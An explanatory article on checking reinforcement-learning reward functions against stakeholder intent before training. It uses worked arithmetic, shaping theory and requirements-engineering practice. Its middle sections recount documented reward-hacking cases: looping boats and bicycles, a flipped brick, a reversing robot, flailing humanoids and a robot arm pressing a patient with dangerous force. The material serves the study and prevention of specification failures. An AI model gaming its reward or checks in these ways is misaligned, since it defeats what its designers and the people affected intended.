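# Validating hand-written reward functions against stakeholder intent before training

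## What does it mean to validate a reward function before training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical reward. A reward function is the code that calculates this reward after each step the agent takes. In a board game, it can be a single line because the rules already define who has won. In most practical tasks, someone has to express a less precise goal, such as a safe and reasonably quick drive across town, as arithmetic, and published attempts have often rewarded something other than the intended goal.

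Validating a reward function means checking that its arithmetic matches what its stakeholders want. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists the stakeholders as passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, and nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents. Before training, these people have no trained agent whose behaviour they could watch and judge. Software developers face a similar difficulty when they check a specification for a system that nobody has built. Requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out, recording and checking what stakeholders need, has settled practices for this. Whether those practices suit reward functions depends on what a reward function fixes before learning begins.

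### States, actions, rewards and returns

A small grid example from Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, illustrates the basic terms. An agent moves between the cells of a grid until it reaches a goal cell. The cell it occupies is the state, and a move up, down, left or right is an action. Every move earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and a trajectory is the complete record of states and actions from start to finish.

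The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. In this grid, the return is the negative of the number of moves, so an agent that starts six moves from the goal and walks straight there has a return of −6, while one that wanders for ten moves has a return of −10. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over chance outcomes. The policy with the highest expected return therefore reaches the goal in the fewest moves on average.

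Many tasks also use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ equal to 1 this is the plain sum.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change which policies are best, so the size of a reward means less than it seems to. Knox points out that adding a constant is harmless only if all the trajectories possible from a given state have the same length, which they don't in the grid. If 2 is added to every reward, each move earns +1 instead of -1, which rewards the agent for staying out of the goal cell as long as it can.

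### A ranking that exists before the agent does

Knox also scores two short drives. In one, a car makes progress for four steps, earning +1 each time, and crashes on the fifth, earning -1, for a return of +3. In the other, the car stays parked for five steps and its return is 0. The reward function therefore ranks the drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. Anyone who prefers the parked car has found a fault in the reward function by adding up a few rewards, without any training.

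As in the example, any reward function, together with a discount factor, assigns a return to every possible trajectory and so ranks them all. Given the agent's possible starting states and how the environment responds to its actions, it also ranks all policies by expected return. This ranking exists before training, and the learning algorithm searches it for a policy near the top. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, accordingly define a human-aligned reward function as one that adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories, a definition that involves neither agents nor learning.

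A reward function can rank single trajectories correctly and still rank policies wrongly, because a policy produces a mixture of outcomes. Suppose that arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, which is a sensible order. A policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above leaving the car parked. Few stakeholders would agree with that ranking. The gaps between the rewards determine how much risk is acceptable, so they need checking as much as the order does.

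Validation must also cover the discount factor, because a stakeholder who approves a table of rewards without knowing it has approved only part of the specification. If the crash penalty in the two-drive example is raised from 1 to 4.5, the crashed drive returns 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 without discounting and correctly ranks below the parked car. With γ at 0.9, the four steps of progress are worth about 3.44 and the penalty, which comes last, shrinks to about 2.95, so the crashed drive ranks above the parked car again. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out when they analyse driving rewards, arguing that it generally shouldn't be part of how such a task is defined, although nearly all the work they reviewed used it as an aid to learning.

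Before training, the trajectories to be compared must come from somewhere other than the agent. They can be recorded from human driving, written by hand, or hypothetical. In a theoretical proposal, Shi and Knox suggest constructing pairs from scratch, with each trajectory reduced to a few measured outcomes such as trip time and cost, and asking people which they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested a related idea on simulated pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway driving. They had language models write a small set of measurable features for each task, then generated hypothetical trajectories by picking feature totals at random within plausible ranges, collected preferences between pairs of them, and fitted a weight to each feature. The resulting reward functions came at least as close to the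 intended one as those learned from real trajectories in the same environments.

That is good evidence that comparisons between imagined trajectories carry usable information about a reward function. It does not show that people can make such comparisons reliably, because the preferences came from a known reward function or a language model. The method also constructs a reward function, whereas validation starts with one that somebody has already written. To measure how well the method worked, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still needed 500 real trajectories, which they collected while training a policy on the correct reward.

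### Outcome reward and shaping reward

The grid reward of −1 per move measures what the designer cares about, time to the goal. But it gives an agent little help early in training, because every move receives the same −1 whether or not it leads anywhere. Driving has the same problem on a larger scale, because much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes clear only at its end, minutes or hours after the decisions that mattered. Designers are therefore tempted to add reward for behaviour that usually leads to success. This is called reward shaping, a name that comes from animal training. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up.

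Knox and colleagues reduce the standard textbook advice to a rule that a reward function should specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. A penalty for changing lanes breaks this rule because it encodes a belief about how good drivers behave, and it discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian at the kerb is acting unpredictably. Outcome terms can also conflict, since rewarding fuel savings may discourage hard acceleration. But if the weights are right, any tradeoff between outcomes that raises the total reward also produces a result the stakeholders prefer overall. A lane-change penalty offers no such assurance, because the car can raise its reward by avoiding the penalty even when that makes every outcome the stakeholders care about worse.

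It is not always clear whether a reward term is a hint or a measure of an outcome. A penalty for driving close to other cars might be a hint about avoiding collisions, or it might measure passengers' unease, which is an outcome in its own right. The code is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows why the term is there can tell which it is.

One kind of shaping comes with a guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add a certain form of extra reward without changing which policies are optimal. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, typically higher for states nearer the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra amount

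F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. When γ is 1, a trajectory that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ collects

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the trajectory is a closed loop, sₙ and s₀ are the same state, so the extra reward is zero regardless of the loop's length.

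An ordinary progress bonus lacks this property. Klassen (2016) shows the difference in a lecture also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, using a bicycle on a line of four positions. The example simplifies a failure that two researchers reported in 1998. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the step from the last position to the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. The alternative is to assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal.

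| | Move forward | Move back | Forward and back again | Straight to the goal from the first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus of 3 for each forward move | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Potential-based shaping | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the bonus, each forward-and-back trip earns 1, so after 107 trips a bicycle that never finishes has earned more than one that rides straight to the goal, and its total keeps growing. With the potential, moving forward still earns an extra 3, but moving back subtracts 3, so the round trip loses 2, just as it did without shaping.

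The general theorem covers discounted rewards and random transitions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the proof that Klassen sets out, potential-based shaping turns Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) depends only on the state, the best action in each state stays the same. The argument extends to nearly optimal policies. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also states a converse in its abstract, that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

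For tasks without discounting, the theorem requires, among other conditions, that every trajectory end in the same terminal state. This matters because the terms in the sum above cancel to leave the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If a designer lets a drive end at the crash site and keep the potential it has built up, the crashed drive keeps a bonus that the parked car never had.

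The guarantee also covers only how the shaped reward relates to the unshaped one, not whether the unshaped one was right. If a reward function ranks a crash above a parked car, correct potential-based shaping will preserve that ranking. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a simulated running humanoid, observes that an engineer could express the intended behaviour in a simple task reward and use the potential to help learning. This separation is useful for validation because stakeholders would then need to check only the task reward. The study adds that most successes in robotics up to that time had used direct shaping, which lacks the guarantee. Where one formula mixes hints for learning with intended outcomes, the whole formula needs validating.

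### Validation, verification and three borrowed practices

*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) defines validation as confirming that an item matches its stakeholders' needs, and verification as confirming that it fulfils its specification. A bridge built exactly to the drawings passes verification but fails validation if the town needed a tunnel.

A reward function is both an implementation and a specification, so it can fail as either. Suppose a design note calls for a penalty of 10 per collision, and the programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus. Verification will find this error because the code doesn't match the note. Now suppose the code matches the note, but a penalty of 10 is too small to outweigh the reward for a fast trip. The code will pass verification because the mistake is in the note. The usual software testing addresses the sign error, but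 the misjudged penalty is a harder problem that requires someone who can speak for the stakeholders.

One reason to validate a reward function before training is to save money. The *Foundation Level Handbook*, the teaching text of the certification body International Requirements Engineering Board (IREB), warns that a wrong requirement can easily cost ten to a hundred times more to repair during implementation or operation than to specify properly at the start. This is a rule of thumb about software and doesn't measure the cost of a wasted training run.

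Review is the main technique. Glinz defines it as an evaluation of a work product by one person or a group to find problems or suggest improvements. In a walkthrough, the author leads reviewers through the document and they ask questions. In an inspection, which is more formal, a group of experts follows a fixed procedure to check the document against set criteria. Both are done without running the system. Reviewers of a reward function can also run its code on a given trajectory and compute the return, even if no agent exists yet.

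An acceptance test, as the glossary defines it, assesses whether a system satisfies its requirements, and customers typically use it to decide whether to take delivery. It requires a finished system, which doesn't exist before training. But test cases are also useful before a system is built. In his course *Requirements Engineering I*, Glinz (2025) recommends at least one acceptance test case for every requirement and notes that such cases help clarify what the requirement means. One of his exercises concerns a chairlift that must keep out skiers without a valid ticket. If a test case has a skier's day ticket expire while she is standing in the queue, the people responsible have to decide what "valid" means before anyone builds the turnstile. Reward functions could be tested in a similar way before training, using concrete cases that stakeholders agree on and that the specification itself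 must pass.

Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement back to its origin, forward to the code and tests that serve it, and across to other requirements it depends on. For a reward function, the links would run between stakeholders' needs and the terms in the formula. Any need or term without a link is then suspect.

Glinz's course divides what these practices examine into three categories: content, work products and context assumptions. Checking content means asking whether the requirements cover the stakeholders' needs and whether the stakeholders have agreed to them. A driving reward that omits passenger comfort has a gap in content. Work products are the documents themselves, which may be inconsistent, redundant or incomplete even when the ideas behind them are sound. The document for a reward function should include the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions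 that end an episode. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten driving papers and found that only one described all of this thoroughly.

Context assumptions are beliefs about the world that must hold for a specification to have its intended effect. IREB gives the example of an automatic gearbox that must engage the parking position only when the car is not moving. The control software cannot sense movement directly, so the engineers use the absence of pulses from a wheel sensor instead. However, a car sliding on ice with locked wheels also sends no pulses. Reward functions contain many such substitutions, since terms such as "progress" or "collision" are always readings from some instrument or simulator variable. A reviewer who checks only the formula will not see where the reading fails to match the fact.

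### How a reward function differs from an ordinary specification

Builders stop once they have met a requirement. When the turnstile keeps out skiers without tickets, nobody gains by keeping them out more thoroughly. A reward function usually has no such stopping point, because training continues towards whatever policy yields a higher return, including policies the designer never considered. Glinz advises testers to consider how often people will use each function of a system. That advice can mislead when testing a reward function, because training changes which trajectories are common. A manoeuvre that no human driver would attempt may become the agent's habit if the formula rewards it, so a reviewer has reason to include strange cases as well as typical ones.

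A reward function also adds its terms into a single number. When somebody notices two conflicting demands in a requirements document, the stakeholders negotiate, but the weights in a reward function settle every conflict whether or not anybody has discussed it. In the two drives, progress earns a positive reward and a collision a negative one, and a reviewer going through the formula line by line would approve both terms. The error is in their ratio, because two steps of progress more than offset the penalty for a crash. Addition hides other errors as well. Leaving out an outcome has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and Knox and colleagues describe how separate penalties for a collision and for repair costs can count the same damage twice.

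Finally, people use their own knowledge when they work from a specification. IREB uses the term "implicit shared understanding" for the common knowledge of needs and context that lets a team leave some requirements unwritten, and it treats reliance on this as normal in fast-moving projects. A developer whose instructions for a delivery robot don't mention pedestrians will ask about them or assume that the robot should not knock anyone over. A learning algorithm receives the reward numbers but has no access to the purpose behind them. For example, in one of Knox's faulty grid designs, the designer marks the moves in each cell that lead towards the goal, and the reward is 0 for those moves and −1 for any other. As long as the marks are correct, the best policy is the right one. If somebody then moves the goal to another cell, a person with the same instructions would understand their purpose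 and walk to the new cell, but the reward function would still penalise every step that departs from the old route.

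## Which reward design failures in robots and games are documented?

Since at least 1998, researchers have reported agents that earned a high return through behaviour nobody wanted, known as specification gaming or reward hacking. Seven cases have records of what the designers intended, what the reward function measured and what the agent did. The four older cases involve a bicycle, a soccer-playing robot, a racing boat and a robot arm that stacked toy bricks. The three recent ones involve a small wheeled robot, a simulated humanoid and a robot that assists patients.

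### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to both balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to *reward shaping* (2021), a set of online study notes, they rewarded progress towards the goal to speed up learning but did not penalise riding away from it, and the agent learned to ride in circles.

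On each lap, as on the forward-and-back trip in Klassen's simplified bicycle example, the agent earns the bonus while it approaches the goal and gets no extra penalty while it moves away.

In Parr's version of the story, the extra reward was for balancing, and the agent circled because turning towards the goal risked a fall. Subtracting reward for riding away from the goal would fix the progress bonus but not the balancing bonus, which the agent earns by staying upright in any direction. To fix the balancing bonus, the designer would have to change its size relative to the reward for arriving.

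The designers of a soccer-playing agent wanted it to score goals, but they added a reward for getting the ball. The agent learned to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it continually without ever trying to score. Ng, Harada and Russell describe the case in a 1999 paper, which traces several well-known "bugs" of this sort to shaping rewards that are not potential-based.

Parr remarks that the rewards for touching the ball and for scoring are hard to balance. In an invented example, each touch earns 1, and a vibrating agent touches the ball every other step, so it averages 0.5 per step. An agent that scores once every 200 steps, with 20 touches on the way, earns (G + 20)/200 per step, where G is the reward for a goal. This is better than vibrating only if G is above 80. If the agent needs 400 steps to score, with the same 20 touches, G has to be above 180. The right value of G depends on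 how well the agent plays, which the designer doesn't know in advance, and an agent at the start of training hardly scores at all.

The boat case differs from both of these because the researchers did not write the reward themselves. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players earn points by hitting targets along the route and that the score does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would still reflect the race.

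OpenAI's boat-racing agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought it was an excellent racer. OpenAI adds that completing the course normally can't earn as high a score as the looping did. Even before training began, the score therefore favored looping over finishing the race, and a better learning algorithm would only have found the loop sooner.

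DeepMind (2020) classifies the points for hitting targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That description fits if the points were added to a reward for finishing, but OpenAI's account mentions no such reward. If there was none, making the points potential-based would have stopped the looping but left the agent indifferent to whether it finished. In that case, the reward was faulty both because the agent could collect points in a loop and because finishing earned nothing. The game's designers had little reason to notice either fault, because they wrote the score for people who already understood the goal of a race.

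### Three faults in one brick-stacking reward

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another one. The arm had 7.5 seconds for this, divided into 150 steps. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for everything else, the agent made no progress, because random movements are very unlikely to produce a stack. The team therefore added rewards for the stages on the way:

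| Term | Condition | Reward in each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |
| Approach to the brick | Rises as the fingertips get closer to the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Approach to the stack | Rises as the grasped brick gets closer to its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |

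While designing these final terms, Popov and colleagues ran into three failures, which they list in a single sentence.

In the best known of these, the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasp reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. The designers reasoned that a brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it, so they used height as a sign of a grip. This is true of the brick as a whole, but a point near one of its faces can rise when the brick tips over, even though the brick still rests on the table. IREB's gearbox relied on the same kind of assumption when it wrongly treated a car with locked wheels as stationary.

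Another version of the reward led the agent to hold the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. A grasp term based on height gives the same reward for every grip, even though the grip matters a great deal for stacking.

In the remaining failure, the agent picked up the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. With the published values, an agent that holds the brick earns 0.25 in every remaining step. Suppose that an attempt to stack succeeds with probability p and then earns 1 per step, that a failed attempt earns nothing more, and that the few steps in between don't matter. The attempt then earns p per remaining step on average, so it is better than holding the brick only if p is above 0.25. If the agent holds the brick right next to its place on the stack, where it can earn up to 0.5 per step, this threshold rises to as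 much as 0.5.

All three faults were in the terms that the team had added to help learning. The plain reward for stacked bricks measured the intended outcome correctly, and its only drawback was that the agent hardly ever received it. In a later experiment, the team started each episode at some point along a successful trajectory from a controller they had already trained. Agents then learned the whole task from the plain reward within a million steps of experience.

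### A product of two negative terms

A reward function can also go wrong when each of its terms is sensible. Isaac Lab's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial in the current documentation of NVIDIA's robot-training software, has an example with the Jetbot, a small wheeled robot that should drive in whatever direction it receives as a command. The reward in each step is

reward = forward speed × alignment,

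where alignment is the dot product of the direction the robot faces and the direction of the command. As Isaac Lab explains, the dot product is large and positive when the two directions agree, zero when they are perpendicular, and large and negative when they are opposite. If both directions are arrows of length 1, a robot moving at speed 1 can earn the following:

| | Drives forwards | Drives in reverse |
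|---|---|---|
| Faces the commanded direction | 1 × 1 = 1 | −1 × 1 = −1 |
| Faces the opposite direction | 1 × −1 = −1 | −1 × −1 = 1 |

The trained Jetbots drove in reverse whenever the command pointed behind them. The reward multiplied two numbers that were both negative when a robot did this, so reversing towards the target earned exactly as much as turning round and driving there. Multiplying the product by a positive weight would not help, because the ranking of behaviours would stay the same.

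According to the tutorial, reversing may even be desirable here. Reversing saves a toy robot on an empty floor a turn, but it would be dangerous for a delivery robot whose only camera faces forwards. Whether the same line of code is right can therefore depend on who the stakeholders are.

### High scores for movements that people reject

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, documents the other two recent cases. It compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, wrote the rewards that the agents trained on. The benchmarks, which are published collections of test tasks, came with their own hand-written rewards. The model never saw the code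 for these rewards, but the researchers used them to judge the trained policies. On the two benchmarks discussed here, most of the methods also used them to decide which training reward to keep.

The study used the walking and crawling tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoid robots. The hand-written walking reward multiplies terms for an upright, standing posture, forward speed up to a target of 1 metre per second, and low control effort (how hard the robot drives its joints). For crawling, the posture term instead requires the robot to keep its body low inside a tunnel. The raters watched 67 learned policies on these tasks. Nine earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The high-scoring robots shown in the study flail as they move forward.

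None of the reward terms describes a step, so a robot can earn reward for keeping its torso upright and moving at the right speed without putting one foot in front of the other. The effort term presumably penalized these robots for flailing, but not enough to lower their scores much.

The raters' criticisms went beyond style. They also judged whether each robot had accomplished its task, and were again harsher than the benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average HumanoidBench clip scored 0.33 by the hand-written reward and 0.10 by the raters' judgement of completion. In most clips, they did not regard the movement as walking or crawling at all.

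One task in Assistax, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm helps a patient with everyday activities, is to scratch an itch on the patient's arm. The hand-written reward combines the distance to the target with terms for orientation, speed, contact force and control effort. One policy earned at least 75 percent of this reward although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. According to the study, which cites a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, this is enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on Assistax's separate human preference reward.

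The designers of this reward included a term for contact force, but it either had too little weight or did not rise steeply enough at dangerous forces. This mistake is easy to make when rewards are added up over an episode of 1,000 steps. A moderate penalty in one step barely changes the total, even though the patient cares more about the worst moment than the average.

The agent did not train on the hand-written reward in either case, so neither case shows what an agent would learn from it directly. They do show that the hand-written rewards rank some very bad trajectories highly, which is a fault in the reward function regardless of where the trajectories come from. The study also obtained comparable HumanoidBench scores from two hand-scripted policies.

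### How closely human ratings and benchmark scores agree

The naturalness and completion judgements come from two raters, both study authors. They watched 257 short, single-episode clips from 22 tasks and produced 300 usable ratings, including 18 from unannounced repeat showings. They used five-point scales to rate completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and, on all but the simplest benchmark, naturalness (whether it did so in the way the rater expected). The clips came in random order, and the raters could not see which method had produced them, though they knew the study's purpose.

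*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* then compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores using rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the clips in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Two of the benchmarks are Meta-World, which consists of table-top tasks for a robot arm, and Gym MuJoCo, which consists of simple simulated bodies that hop, swim or balance.

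| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.76) |

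Only the HumanoidBench row compares people's judgments with a hand-written reward function. The other benchmarks use a separate measure of success, such as the flag Meta-World sets when the arm completes its task. The 0.78 for Meta-World is therefore evidence that people can recognise success in simple tasks on video, not that Meta-World's reward function is sound.

The HumanoidBench correlation of 0.26 is also hard to interpret. Nearly all the human ratings there are close to zero, so they differ little, and a correlation computed from such ratings tends to be low even if the score is reasonable. The difference between the two averages is clearer evidence that the reward is too generous.

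On Assistax, by contrast, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark did. According to the study, this is because the arm reaches the patient and holds a plausible pose, but the camera is too far away to show whether the tool touches its target. Contact force is also hard to see. A low correlation can therefore mean either that the score is wrong or that the raters could not see what mattered, and the second explanation is more likely for Assistax.

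Naturalness is harder to judge than completion. The two raters' completion ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 over the 24 clips that both rated, compared with 0.54 for naturalness over 17 clips. The naturalness ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the benchmark scores, and some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must come from disagreement between the raters. HumanoidBench was the exception, since 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident of all 73. Across all the benchmarks, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings.

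The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 judge completion. Its ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human ratings for policies with low scores, but for those with high scores its average gap was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The model was therefore least reliable on the policies a designer would be most likely to keep.

The two raters helped design the study, so they cannot stand in for patients, carers or the public. Their judgment of the humanoids is still hard to dispute, because hardly anyone would describe frantic flailing as walking. The correlations are less certain, especially on Assistax, where the interval ranges from no agreement to strong agreement.

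### Types of fault

The faults in the seven cases fall into five types, and some cases have more than one. The last column gives a change to the reward function that would remove the fault.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus that the agent can collect in a loop | Bicycle, soccer player, boat | Subtract the bonus again when the agent goes back, as potential-based shaping does |
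| A proxy measured at the wrong place | Flipped brick | Measure a point that rises only if the whole brick does |
| A missing attribute | Boat (finishing), unsuitable grip on the brick, humanoid (manner of walking) | Add a term for it |
| A wrong weight | Soccer player, brick held and not stacked, probably the force on the patient's arm | Change the ratio between the terms, or make the penalty rise steeply at dangerous values |
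| Terms that combine wrongly | Jetbot | Count forward speed only when it is positive |

The repairs differ in how much the designer has to know. A designer who understands shaping theory can remove a loop bonus without asking what the task is for, and arithmetic is enough to find the two negative terms in the Jetbot's reward. Fixing the wrong reference point on the brick requires knowing how the simulator measures positions. When an attribute is missing, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so the designer has to learn from somewhere else that the attribute matters. Weights also depend on the stakeholders, because only they can decide how much patient discomfort a quicker scratch is worth.

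Classifying a failure requires knowing the exact reward terms, which tend to differ between accounts. In the bicycle case, one account describes a bonus for progress and another describes a bonus for balance. Accounts of the boat case differ on whether the points were the game's whole score or an addition to some other reward. Popov and colleagues attribute the brick failure to a faulty reference point but print only the corrected terms. The Jetbot case is the only one where the published code is the version that failed.

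### Why the published cases are a biased sample

These cases were published because somebody noticed them and thought them worth describing, which favours vivid failures. A burning boat circling a lagoon is striking to watch, and OpenAI itself calls the behaviour "harmless and amusing". A car that brakes slightly too late because one weight is 20 percent too low is harder to notice, and its designers may never find out. Popov and colleagues mentioned their three failures in passing, in a paper mainly about faster learning, and other teams have presumably fixed similar mistakes without mentioning them.

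The sample also favours visible failures. A bicycle going round in circles is easy to see, but the force on the patient's arm was discovered because the simulator records forces. Faults that appear only in unmeasured quantities are probably underrepresented in the literature.

These cases therefore show that each type of fault occurs, but not how often. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores within each task, so even 9 in 67 is not a failure rate. Estimating how common faults are would require reward functions chosen without regard to whether they had failed. Knox and colleagues came closer by examining published reward functions for autonomous driving, and found flaws in nearly all of them.

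## Why are faulty reward functions usually found only after training?

Most designers test a reward function by training an agent on it. They watch what the agent does, adjust the reward and train again until they are satisfied. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design. They reviewed papers on driving, and eight of the research groups behind those papers told them how they had designed their rewards. All eight wrote the reward as a weighted sum, then changed the weights or terms by hand until the agent drove acceptably.

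The practice extends beyond driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 of them had refined it by trial and error. Faults turn up after training largely because designers rarely check for them earlier. To evaluate their reward functions, 18 had watched the agent after training, 15 had plotted some measure of performance, and only 2 had scored example trajectories, the one method on the list that doesn't require training.

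Trial and error does catch some faults. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in published driving rewards, and they suspect that the designers had found and closed any this way. But each check requires a training run. For the racing game Gran Turismo 7, a full run takes about ten days on one data-centre graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*). The behaviour the designer sees also depends on the learning algorithm, not just on the reward.

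### The same reward with different learning algorithms

Booth and colleagues measured this dependence in a small game, Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating relieves hunger for a single step. Drinking ends thirst, which then returns with a 10 percent chance on each step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

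A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 of them, leaving out some that were obviously wrong. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates), trained again, and compared how the reward functions ranked by task score. They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 reward functions that experts had written.

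| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the four other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

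Kendall's tau, the correlation used here, is the share of pairs of reward functions that both set-ups rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.07 means that they ranked about 53.5 percent of pairs in the same order, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

The same reward function could do well in one set-up and badly in another. One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further training runs, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 avoided hunger on about 47 of the 200 steps, averaged over all of training, compared with about 6 for agents with a discount factor of 0.99.

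The results for the discount factor are the hardest to interpret, because changing it alters how a reward function ranks trajectories, so even a perfect learner would behave differently. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm doesn't affect that ranking, yet most of those correlations are also close to zero. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of how well a reward function trains. All the results also come from a single small game. Still, a good or bad result after training is only weak evidence of whether the reward function is right. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it suits one set-up at the expense of others, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its own data but not new data.

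The timing of a comparison between rewards can also matter. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and scored the results on a common measure. In a simulated robot-arm task, comparisons early in training were unstable or favoured a reward with many intermediate hints, while later ones favoured a reward closer to the task itself. A designer who compares short runs to save time could therefore discard the better reward.

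### Thirty experts and a small game

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had about an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They could train agents, watch them play and see graphs of the task score. The ten best results earned a bonus.

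Sixteen of the 30 participants (53 percent) submitted a reward function whose best policy was not the best policy for the task. The grid was small enough for the researchers to compute the best policy directly, so this result doesn't depend on any agent's luck in training. Nearly all participants (97 percent) had added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task score alone.

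To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues took the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layout of the grid. They then trained new agents on all of these people's reward functions, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), a function they had tried and dropped clearly beat their final choice with at least one algorithm. That standard is easy to meet, since a dropped function had to do better with only one of the three algorithms, but some of the gaps were large. With DDQN, agents trained on one participant's discarded function avoided hunger on about 28 steps per episode, while agents trained on the submitted function did so on fewer than one.

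### Judging steps when the agent adds them up

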